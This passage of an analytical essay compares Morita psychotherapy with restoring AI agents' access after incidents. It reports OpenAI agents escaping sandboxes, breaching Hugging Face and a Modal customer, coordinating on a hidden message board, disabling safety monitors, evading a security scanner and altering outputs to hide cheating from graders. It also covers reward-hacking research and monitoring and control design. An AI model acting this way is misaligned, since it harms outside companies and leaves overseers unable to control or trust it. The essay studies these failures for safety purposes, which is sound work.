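The largest run waited more than five weeks after 20 July, but the breach was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. One condition for that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face breach, but a different model from the same family had gained administrator access to the package service in a separate test on 19 July.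 OpenAI would have needed stronger controls for Astra even without the breach, so the length of the pause does not show how long restoration after an incident should take.

OpenAI restored access in an order somewhat like Morita's. It began with heavy restriction, then allowed a limited form of work, and left the most demanding work until late. But the main model never went through these stages. OpenAI resumed training and testing advanced models with tools, using other models under new rules, whereas Morita gave activities back to the patient who had lost them. This restoration is therefore little evidence of whether a misbehaving agent can earn its permissions back.

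### The new conditions

Research work must now meet stricter conditions before it resumes. Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated sandbox. The sandbox and the wider cluster must each have their own network barriers, so that one failure does not open a route to the internet. High-risk jobs are not allowed any direct or indirect internet access, though some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web material.

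OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, monitoring applies whenever the model has tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models, not counting training, although the amount varies a lot between jobs.

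The monitoring is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule changes what happens when the staff are unsure. On 27 June, they had a real alert and a partial explanation, and they let the test continue. Under the new rule, knowing which test had caused the activity would not have justified continuing, because the activity was genuine. But pausing a test still depends on staff doing what OpenAI expects. When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

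According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident. The monitoring also only helps while it is on. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents disabled or weakened their monitoring in October, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

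OpenAI has also promised that its revised response plan will specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve restoration. This addresses one of the weaknesses of early July, when some people had the knowledge and others had the authority to act on it. The company has not said publicly which person or committee will approve a restoration.

OpenAI is also changing how its models behave. It is expanding its use of automated graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These measures address what the July repair missed, but they affect future models, not the quarantined one.

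### What OpenAI did not publish

The most important omission is the exit criteria. On 18 August OpenAI said it was holding back its largest run while smaller ones tested its safeguards and provided more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that the company had restarted the run "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". It does not give the smaller runs' results or explain how good they had to be.

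Putting safeguards in place does not show how Astra behaves. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports good results for Astra in honeypot tests but does not say whether it required them before restarting the run. Also, the run was for future versions of Astra, which may behave differently after more training.

In its technical report, OpenAI promises thresholds for intervening during training, based on how serious the misbehaviour is, but gives no figures. The company also hasn't published the exact dates of the two-week pause, how many workloads it paused and restored, or who approved the restart. The 30-minute rule covers when staff should pause, but there is no published rule for how far back an activity must go afterwards.

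OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep some of this private, because a precise account of its defences could help an attacker. Publishing a criterion for the model's behaviour, such as no unauthorised access attempts in a certain number of tests, would probably reveal much less. Without such a criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI restarted the run because the run had met a standard or because OpenAI was satisfied overall.

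The independent review does not answer this question either. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, mostly between 7 and 13 July, studying how the agents had behaved. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not see the company's technical report before publication. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings and suggest improvements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the repairs.

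### Criticism and a second pause

Much of the outside criticism was about how long OpenAI took to notice the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and pointed out that the company had not published the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer her question about them. Those instructions matter for restoration because a test whose instructions tell agents to succeed by any means might need rewriting before anyone runs it again.

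Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the alerts OpenAI had failed to act on. It also reported that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena and that other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. OpenAI largely accepted the criticism about the warnings. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

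eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* objected that the pause was "narrower than the word implies". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, likewise described it as covering only some aspects of training. A narrow pause can be reasonable if the operator knows which work is dangerous. But OpenAI had got this wrong before the breach, when it concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and left the ExploitGym runs without it. That is a good argument for starting with a broad pause, as OpenAI did on 20 July, and narrowing it after examining each job.

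Responding to doubts about OpenAI's priorities, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI development, according to a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter's writer argued that OpenAI was responding to misbehaviour that had become too visible to ignore. Whatever the motive, the delay to OpenAI's largest run is at least some evidence that the company was willing to accept a setback.

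Four weeks after restarting that run, OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents found keys for obtaining government data but gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

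These incidents suggest that OpenAI restarted the run before it had a full account of what its agents had already done. They happened in the summer, so they do not show that the restarted run was misbehaving. "Confident" is no more precise than the reasons OpenAI gave in August. It is unclear when OpenAI resumed training after this second pause, or what evidence persuaded it to do so.

### Other documented restorations

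The best-documented case of restoring a model after misbehaviour also comes from OpenAI and began before the Hugging Face breach. It is the pause that thezvi praised for its openness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a small number of staff had been using. During one task, the staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub because the task's instructions said to. In another case, it deliberately evaded a security scanner that had blocked it.

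OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. Because each action may look harmless by itself, OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

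Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then gave access back to a limited group. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It was also adjusting the monitor, which it had deliberately made cautious, to interrupt people less often.

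This is much closer to restoring an agent's permissions than the return of OpenAI's largest training run was. OpenAI gave the model that had misbehaved its access back after making changes aimed at what it had done wrong and running a test based on the same failures. But OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or how many bad actions the safeguards missed. Chance also affects what a model does, so it might behave well in a replay even if the fault remains.

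OpenAI's judgment of severity is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran. Calling this low severity makes sense if only the damage done matters, but the model's decision would have been the same if the command had worked.

The timing makes the July failure harder to understand. OpenAI had already restored this model's access, with new tests and monitoring, by about the time it put the cybersecurity agents back to work after a two-day repair. Different teams may have handled the two cases, or staff may have seen one as a fault in a model and the other as a fault in a server. OpenAI evidently knew how to restore access more carefully but had not made that its normal procedure.

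Neither Anthropic nor Meta seems to have published an account comparable to OpenAI's of how it restored access after its own models' breaches. There also appears to be no such account for the incidents involving coding agents at Amazon and at Replit, a company that sells an AI programming tool.

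## Which clinical assumptions fail when the patient is an AI agent?

Five assumptions in Morita's treatment may not hold for software. One is that restriction itself helps the patient. Before OpenAI gave its long-running model back to staff, it trained the model to remember instructions better and built a monitor for it. The weeks without access did not produce either change by themselves.

### Does restriction heal?

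Wu explains that Morita forbade new patients to relieve their symptoms in any way, so that they could watch a symptom peak and decline on its own. LeVine attributes the change in the patient to going through the stages.

There is no reason to give an agent a fixed week of "bed rest", because a pause does not change a language model. The model works from its weights, the numbers set during training, and these stay the same while nobody is training it. If OpenAI takes its main research model out of storage in a year, the model will have the same tendencies it had in July. A pause only gives people time to read the logs, find the cause and repair it. OpenAI's two-day repair in early July failed because the staff had not understood the problem, and the same repair would have failed if they had spent two months on it.

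Many agents also have a memory, such as notes on earlier jobs that the software shows to the model again. An agent can change through its memory, but only while it is working, and it may get worse. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent complete three rounds of programming problems and save the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when shown the saved strategies, although its weights had not changed. A period of light work could therefore leave an agent less safe.

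An agent that learns could also become too cautious. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, simulated a robot searching for food on a grid. The robot kept making long detours around places it had learned to avoid, even when it could see the whole grid and a shorter route was safe. A refund agent whose notes record forty rejected payments might refuse refunds that customers are owed. Howard's robot is much simpler than a language model, so tests are needed to show whether a refund agent would behave this way.

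In the comparison's defense, Morita was trying to break a loop, and software can have loops too. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) applies to language models a theory that a mental disorder consists of symptoms that keep causing one another. The theory doesn't require the model to have feelings or a body. If an agent were caught in such a loop, removing whatever sustained it might help.

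A similar loop formed before the Hugging Face breach, when the messages that agents left for one another drew in more agents. Wiping the message board interrupted it only briefly. This would probably not have surprised Morita, who did not think that breaking the loop was enough. An operator can clear an agent's recent messages in seconds, but changing the model's tendencies takes retraining. Restricting an agent can therefore interrupt its bad behaviour, but people have to make the repair.

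### Is it the same agent at the end?

A Morita therapist used what they learned about a patient at one stage to guide the next. This assumed that the patient, though expected to change during treatment, would remain the same person. An AI agent's underlying model can be replaced between stages while its stored memory is kept, so what was learned about the old model may not apply to the new one.

Operators do roughly this when they move an agent to a new model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They wrote a role for an office assistant that follows the rules and three memories of it resisting pressure to cut corners. They gave both to three models, asked each how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, presented a workplace dilemma, and then challenged its decision. They did 5,760 runs across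 12 regulated fields, including comparison runs without the role and memories.

| Model | Runs with a strong promise to comply | Runs that complied after pressure | Effect of the role and memories on compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 |
| GLM | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 |

Switching an agent between Gemma and either DeepSeek or GLM changed compliance by more than the normal variation between runs, but switching between DeepSeek and GLM did not. The differences were small, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 5.3 points for the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek. Still, an agent moved from Gemma to GLM would keep its memories of resisting pressure but give in slightly more often. Adding an instruction to stay true to its established principles after the update made no clear difference.

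An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Many agents rely on text files that describe their skills, values and limits. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) notes that people, other software and the agent itself may all edit these files. Most edits are harmless, which makes a rare harmful one hard to spot. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also gave very different results with and without the product software around it, so a good record in one setup may not apply in another.

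The record is even harder to interpret when an agent runs as several copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability, discusses whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting agents by looking for coherent sets of beliefs and desires. An operator has the more practical problem of deciding whether one copy's behaviour is evidence about the others.

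In the Hugging Face breach, agents in the same test reacted differently to the message board. OpenAI quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and declined to join, while others took part. An operator who had watched only that agent might have trusted an unsafe model. An incident in one copy should therefore count against every copy with the same model and setup, but one copy's good behaviour should be treated as only a single sample of how the others might act.

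### What should void an agent's record?

AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to an agent into three levels of risk. Minor rewording of its instructions needs only automated tests. Connecting a new tool or restructuring the instructions also requires review by a colleague. A new model, a new category of tool, altered guardrails or more autonomy requires approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Neither this guidance nor AWS's four-tier scheme specifies whether the agent keeps its earned score after a change.

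In *Earned, Not Configured*, the blogger shyanming argues against either wiping or keeping an agent's record whenever its model changes. Wiping it would discard months of evidence and discourage upgrades, while keeping it would assume that the surrounding software had earned the record without the model. The blogger suggests suspending the evidence, running important past cases on the new model and comparing the results. This is sensible, but after an incident those cases must include the incident itself. Otherwise the new model could pass by handling ordinary refunds well.

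The tests should also examine what the agent does. All of Kang and colleagues' models promised to comply, so asking a new model about the refund policy would be nearly useless.

An agent's good record and its incident history should have different expiry rules. For the refund agent, the rules might be as follows.

| Change | Good record | Incident history |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the instructions | Keep after a quick automatic test | Keep |
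| New instructions or a new tool | Suspend for the jobs affected until retested | Keep, unless the change repairs the cause and passes a test of it |
| Erased or rewritten memory | Suspend for jobs that use the memory | Keep, unless memory was the cause and a test confirms the repair |
| New or retrained model | Suspend for every job | Keep until the new model passes tests based on the incident |
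| More copies | Apply only to copies with the same model and setup | Apply to every copy that could share the cause |

Without the last column, an operator could clear an agent's history simply by installing a new version of the model.

Morita's stages assume that one patient passes through all of them. This is false for most agents in ordinary use, but an operator can make it true by saving the exact model, instructions and memory and using them unchanged throughout restoration. This keeps the agent more constant than any therapist could keep a patient. However, the frozen agent will miss improvements, and its supplier may withdraw the model. Freezing also prevents further repairs, so the operator should repair the agent before freezing it.

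### Why rehabilitate an agent at all?

Morita had to help the person in front of him. According to Wu, he told patients who hesitated about going back to work that they would never recover unless they stuck to their jobs. By contrast, a shop with a faulty refund agent can reinstall last month's version, have the model retrained or buy a different agent.

*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* argues against simply resetting an agent. It proposes that engineers first diagnose the agent by looking for statistically unusual behaviour and matching it to a catalogue of AI disorders, modelled on the manual that psychiatrists use. They would then correct the fault with as little disturbance as possible, to avoid unexpected effects elsewhere.

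The argument is convincing for an agent that has learned something useful and hard to replace, such as two years of notes on a shop's suppliers. But treating an agent by retraining it can also have unexpected effects, while going back to a saved version at least produces an agent that people have seen at work. The paper includes no experiment comparing treatment with resetting, and no actual case of an agent that was too valuable to reset.

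A later proposal, *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), describes 32 AI dysfunctions in psychiatric language, with names such as "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for an agent stuck in needless loops of reasoning. It stresses that this language is an analogy to mental illness. In a small trial of the catalogue, 12 people read 20 short cases and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most popular diagnosis for a case.

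People seem able to use the labels fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that the labels help anyone choose a repair. In one case from 2023, an ordinary bug in how ChatGPT temporarily stored data showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. One of the available diagnoses, "Cross-Session Context Shunting", describes the symptom accurately but would not help an engineer find the bug. Morita's diagnosis of *shinkeishitsu* was more useful for choosing a treatment because it came with a theory of what kept the patient ill.

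Howard's work on machine "neurosis" also supports rehabilitation less than its title suggests. One of his robots gets stuck moving back and forth between two squares, and a small penalty for undoing its last move frees it. But Howard argues that such local fixes can leave a larger fault in place, as when the robot continues to avoid a safe route. He proposes having software generate difficult environments until the robot's worst failures appear, then redesigning the robot if necessary.

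Resetting has limits too. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a new description of itself that favoured quick, decisive answers, then let it collect memories from users who rewarded speed. When he restored the original description but left the memories, the agent did not fully return to its old behaviour. Another model scored the strength of the new style at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the partial reset. The share of the change that remained was therefore:

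(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This experiment was small, with one family of models and five test tasks. It is also better evidence against resetting half an agent than against resetting all of it, because the agent that scored 2.0 had the original description and no memories, as it would after a complete reset.

But a complete reset may be difficult. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, warns that search indexes, learned skills and outside files can preserve a change's effects after someone removes its source. For example, the refund agent might have saved a faulty refund procedure in a shared folder, where the restored version from last month would find it.

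Morita's patients did not have to justify being treated instead of replaced, but a shop needs a reason to rehabilitate an agent. Replacing the agent would not help if the fault was in the shop's mail filter, and going back to an earlier version would not help if that version had the same fault from training. The agent's memory may also be valuable enough to justify a careful repair, and a replacement would bring unknown faults. But if a clean, tested version exists and little would be lost, the shop should use it.

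### Who benefits, and who is at risk?

Morita's patients wanted relief and were willing to endure some distress to get it. They were also unlikely to hurt anyone. Wu reports that Morita considered them too scrupulous and conscientious for reckless or violent acts. If Kora had misjudged his patient's readiness for the streetcar, the patient would have suffered only brief distress.

An agent does not come to treatment with a complaint of its own. *Psychopathia Machinalis* uses psychiatric vocabulary but does not claim that AI systems are conscious or feel distress. The operator is usually the one who wants the agent back at work, while much of the risk falls on people outside the company.

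During the Hugging Face breach, an agent looking for test answers found an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agent took control of part of the application, which gave it a base for later attacks. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Axios that the customer's assets had been hacked. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said its agents had accessed four accounts on four outside services. As far as is known, none of the account holders had agreed to take part in the test, and OpenAI did not ask them before resuming it on 7 July.

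A Morita therapist could accept a setback, such as a patient panicking in public, because the patient had agreed to the treatment and might benefit from the experience, but a shop cannot let its agent pay the wrong people for the sake of the agent's progress. Morita also took a patient's boredom during bed rest as a sign of readiness for the next stage. The shop cannot treat eagerness the same way, because an agent that asks for its payment tool back may only be repeating its instructions to process refunds, and the shop's own eagerness to restore the tool probably reflects its backlog of work.

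Psychiatry has always treated some people who might harm others, so comparing an AI agent to a patient has some merit. At Sugamo Hospital, Morita's mentor, Shuzo Kure, abolished chains and shackles and introduced more humane treatment. A mental hospital has to consider the safety of staff and other patients when it removes a restraint. In that respect, an AI operator is more like Kure than like Morita, who treated patients in his own house. But Morita designed his four stages for selected patients who came to him for help, so this similarity is a better reason to learn from psychiatry in general than to copy his sequence.

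This assumption fails the most seriously of the five. The people who depend on the agent's work should not be the only ones who decide when it returns. After a concussion, a health professional must clear a player for full contact, even if the coach needs the player sooner. An operator could require approval from someone responsible for the customers and outside companies that another failure would affect.

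### Is harder work the next step in risk?

Morita ordered activities roughly by how demanding they were, with knitting before heavy cleaning and both before a trip into town. Being able to sweep as well as knit did not make a patient more dangerous.

An agent's permissions can be dangerous in combination. The refund agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read them and send messages outside the shop:

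read private records AND send email → leak private records

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves the general point that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof requires only three capabilities and one rule like the one above. Approving each part of a system separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole is safe.

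The number of combinations also grows quickly. With *n* permissions, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more, of which *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 are pairs. Ten permissions make 1,013 combinations, including 45 pairs. If the shop restores them one at a time, the second permission creates one new combination and the tenth creates 511. Most of these will be harmless, but even a trivial permission should be checked carefully if the agent already has nine others.

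*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a public collection of 1,520 add-on skills for agents. Of these, 651 passed an individual safety check. The researchers' scanner then checked all 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills and flagged 22.25% as potentially dangerous. In one kind of flagged pair, one skill could read files and the other could send data over the internet.

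The scanner was designed to flag too much rather than too little. After people checked 200 of the flagged cases with help from two language models, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the warnings were real. Because one pair can trigger several warnings, they also estimated the share of all pairs that were risky, which was about 4%. That would be some 8,600 pairs that a skill-by-skill check would miss.

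Whether an agent uses a dangerous combination of permissions depends on its model. Wang and colleagues directly asked several models to carry out an attack that involved downloading and running a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Models were most willing to comply when they had no add-on skills installed, so the skills did not cause the willingness. An agent that has just misbehaved is therefore a poor candidate for a risky combination of permissions, even if each one looks harmless.

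Checking each action separately would miss this kind of problem. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company. Each step may be permitted. The paper calls this "permission laundering" and proposes attaching to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to places on both lists.

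Suppose a customer record may go only to the refunds folder, while the shop's price list may go to the refunds folder or into an email. A summary that uses both may go only to the refunds folder. Rewriting the data cannot add to the places it is allowed to go. The method works only if the lists of allowed destinations are right and the data moves through the software that checks them.

A dangerous combination of permissions can also be split between agents. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) predicts that this risk will grow as teams of agents work across several sessions. The shop would have to consider the refund agent's permissions together with those of any agent it can pass data to.

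Permissions can be risky in combination, which is a reason to have stages but not to order them by difficulty. A company that lets staff switch ten permissions on and off individually might have to consider any of the 1,013 combinations of two or more. If it allows only four sets, it can test each set as a whole. A later set doesn't have to include everything in an earlier one. The agent could lose access to full customer records when it gains the ability to send email, much as Morita's patients lost the right to lie in bed during the day when they started light work.

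### What still carries over

Restricting an agent while the cause of an incident is unknown still makes sense, because it limits further harm even if it does not improve the agent. The restriction should last until people have found and fixed the cause. If they never find it, the shop must either replace the agent or permanently limit the damage it can do.

It also helps to change only a few things at a time. If the refund agent gets a new model, an email account and a higher payment limit on the same morning and payments go wrong that afternoon, nobody will know which change to reverse. Morita followed this principle only loosely, since patients who got out of bed for the second stage began working, going outdoors and, usually, keeping a diary at about the same time. The shop can restore one permission, test the new combination and then restore the next.

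Morita's preference for real tasks is perhaps the most useful part of his method for an operator. He told patients with writer's cramp to stop practising their handwriting and write only when they had something to communicate, because practice kept their attention on the hand instead of the message. Wu reports that Morita considered most of them cured and pointed to their improved handwriting.

The reason is different for an agent, whose behaviour can change with its instructions and surrounding software. The refund agent should therefore handle the shop's actual emails with the setup it will have when it returns to full work. Staff can still check and pay the refunds themselves, so a mistake in a draft does not cost a customer money. Morita seldom had to separate the work from its consequences in this way, because a badly swept yard could do little harm.

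## How much does good behaviour at one stage prove about the next?

If Morita's theory was right, a patient's growing wish to be active was a reasonable sign that bed rest could end, because a patient who wasn't ready would be less likely to show it. An agent's eagerness to work is little evidence that it is ready, because a faulty agent will usually offer to continue too.

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that its refund agent is fixed, and that 98% of fixed agents and 97% of faulty ones would report that they were ready. After hearing the agent's report, the shop should put the chance at:

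0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.97) = 50.3%

The shop has learned almost nothing from the report. Any other evidence about an agent can be judged the same way, by asking how often a faulty agent would produce it too.

Eagerness was part of the problem in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, some also tried to erase or alter their own outputs so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. An operator who relied on an agent's own account of its work would be most misled in cases like these.

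### What fifty clean actions can show

What an agent does is better evidence than what it reports, but a short record of good behaviour proves less than most people would guess. If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of its actions, and each action is independent of the others, its chance of getting through *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The answer comes from solving:

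(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent completes n actions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After fifty clean actions the limit is about 6%, so a shop that uses the agent for refunds cannot rule out that it gets one in seventeen wrong.

| Clean actions in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that an agent failing once in 1,000 actions gets this far |
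|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

AWS bases an agent's score on 50 recent actions, which is enough to catch a frequent fault. If the refund agent still made mistakes in 5% of its payments, it would have only an 8% chance of making 50 clean ones in a row, so a clean record would raise a shop's confidence that the fault had gone from 50% to about 93%. But if the original fault appeared once in 1,000 payments, the same record would raise that confidence only to about 51%. At 2,000 refunds a month, an agent that still had this fault would fail about twice a month.

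The number of actions needed therefore depends on how often the shop could tolerate a failure. The shop would need about 30,000 clean actions to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. One failure among *n* actions raises the upper limit on that rate from about 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

Allowing retries also makes a passed test weaker evidence. The agent that fails in 5% of payments would probably not pass a test of fifty, but if the shop lets it try again with a new batch after each failure, it has a 55% chance of passing within ten attempts. If the shop then counted only the clean batch, it would badly underestimate the agent's failure rate. The shop has to keep the failed batches in the record unless somebody has changed the agent since.

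### Fifty actions may amount to nine

The formula assumes that each action is an independent trial, but real jobs come in groups. Fifty refund requests in one morning might be five batches of ten, each about one faulty product and worded almost identically. If the agent handles the first request in a batch correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too.

Survey researchers have a standard correction for this. If the groups contain *m* cases each, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then *n* cases are worth roughly:

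*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If fifty refunds come in groups of ten and the correlation within each group (ρ) is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as nine independent refunds, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 6% to nearly 30%.

Agents can also influence one another. One of OpenAI's agents planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused when it recognised that this would harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, reasoning that it now had authorisation. Testing the first agent alone, even a thousand times, would have shown it stopping when it should, but not how it would act alongside other agents.

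Reviewers may also miss some failures. If they notice only a share *s* of them, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). The shop could estimate *s* from the planted errors that Weber and Taneja recommend for checking whether reviewers are still paying attention. If staff caught half of the planted errors, the upper limit after fifty apparently clean refunds would be 12%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and when staff came across them in August, they found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts,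 had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That makes it less likely that many more are hidden in Anthropic's files. But dividing four by 481 million would not give Claude's failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no way to reach an outside system. The calculation should include only runs in which the agent could have failed in the relevant way.

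### When the work is too easy

Morita's patients began with light tasks, and an agent would do the same. But an agent may do easy work perfectly without ever being in the situation in which it misbehaves.

OpenAI's analysis of the breach gives the clearest figures on this. The ExploitGym test has 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

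(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An operator who had tested these agents on the 700 solvable tasks would have seen very little of the message board. Agents used the board to share stolen logins and methods of attack, though discussing a task there is not the same as attacking another company.

Agents were also more likely to take part in the message board when OpenAI allowed them to do more reasoning. The company had let some models reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their full abilities. An early stage that limits an agent to ten-minute jobs could miss a fault that appears in the third hour of a longer job.

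A stage can be too easy because nothing blocks the agent, even if the work is intellectually demanding. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several documents stored on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way and eventually tried to break through the internal package service. Filling in a spreadsheet is ordinary office work, and being blocked seems to have brought out the behaviour.

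Suppose the refund agent behaves perfectly when it can find the order, but invents a way to pay in one out of five cases where the order is missing. While it drafts simple refunds, only 1% of orders are missing, so its failure rate is 0.2% and it has a 90% chance of producing fifty clean drafts in a row. The shop then promotes it to disputed refunds, where 20% of orders are missing. Its failure rate rises to 4%, twenty times as high, although the agent hasn't changed.

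### Good conduct in conversation

Training can produce a similar gap, in which a model behaves better in the setting where its developers trained and tested it but still behaves badly in another. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where those cheats worked. Earning a reward this way, without doing the task as intended, is called reward hacking.

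The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The model then went through standard safety training, with prompts like those in an ordinary chat. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled a chat, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Anyone who checked the model only by talking to it would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests that the misalignment persisted at least partly because the original training was too narrow.

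The experiment shows that such a gap can remain after a repair that looks successful. It does not show how common these gaps are in commercial models, because the researchers deliberately created this model's fault.

### The same model with different instructions

An agent's instructions and software can affect its behaviour as much as the difficulty of its work does. In OpenAI's early tests after the breach, attacks on outside systems could be more than 100 times rarer when models ran with the instructions and software from its products than when they ran with the short, general instructions it gives research models. The instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds, among other things.

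Suppose an agent completes 300 clean runs in the product setup, which limits its failure rate there to about 1%. If removing the product's instructions could multiply that rate by 100, the 300 runs place no limit on the failure rate without those instructions.

OpenAI also went back over some of the agents' runs from the breach with "auto-review", a feature in which another model checks any action that needs special permission. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But a clean record under auto-review may mean either that the agent behaved well or that it tried something forbidden and the reviewer blocked it. The operator has to check for blocked attempts to find out which.

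### OpenAI's honeypot tests

A honeypot test offers an agent a tempting forbidden action, which directly addresses the problem of easy work. OpenAI made one from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It put the models in a simulated copy of the test environment, told them to develop exploits, and observed whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. The safeguards in the test recorded what happened but did not intervene.

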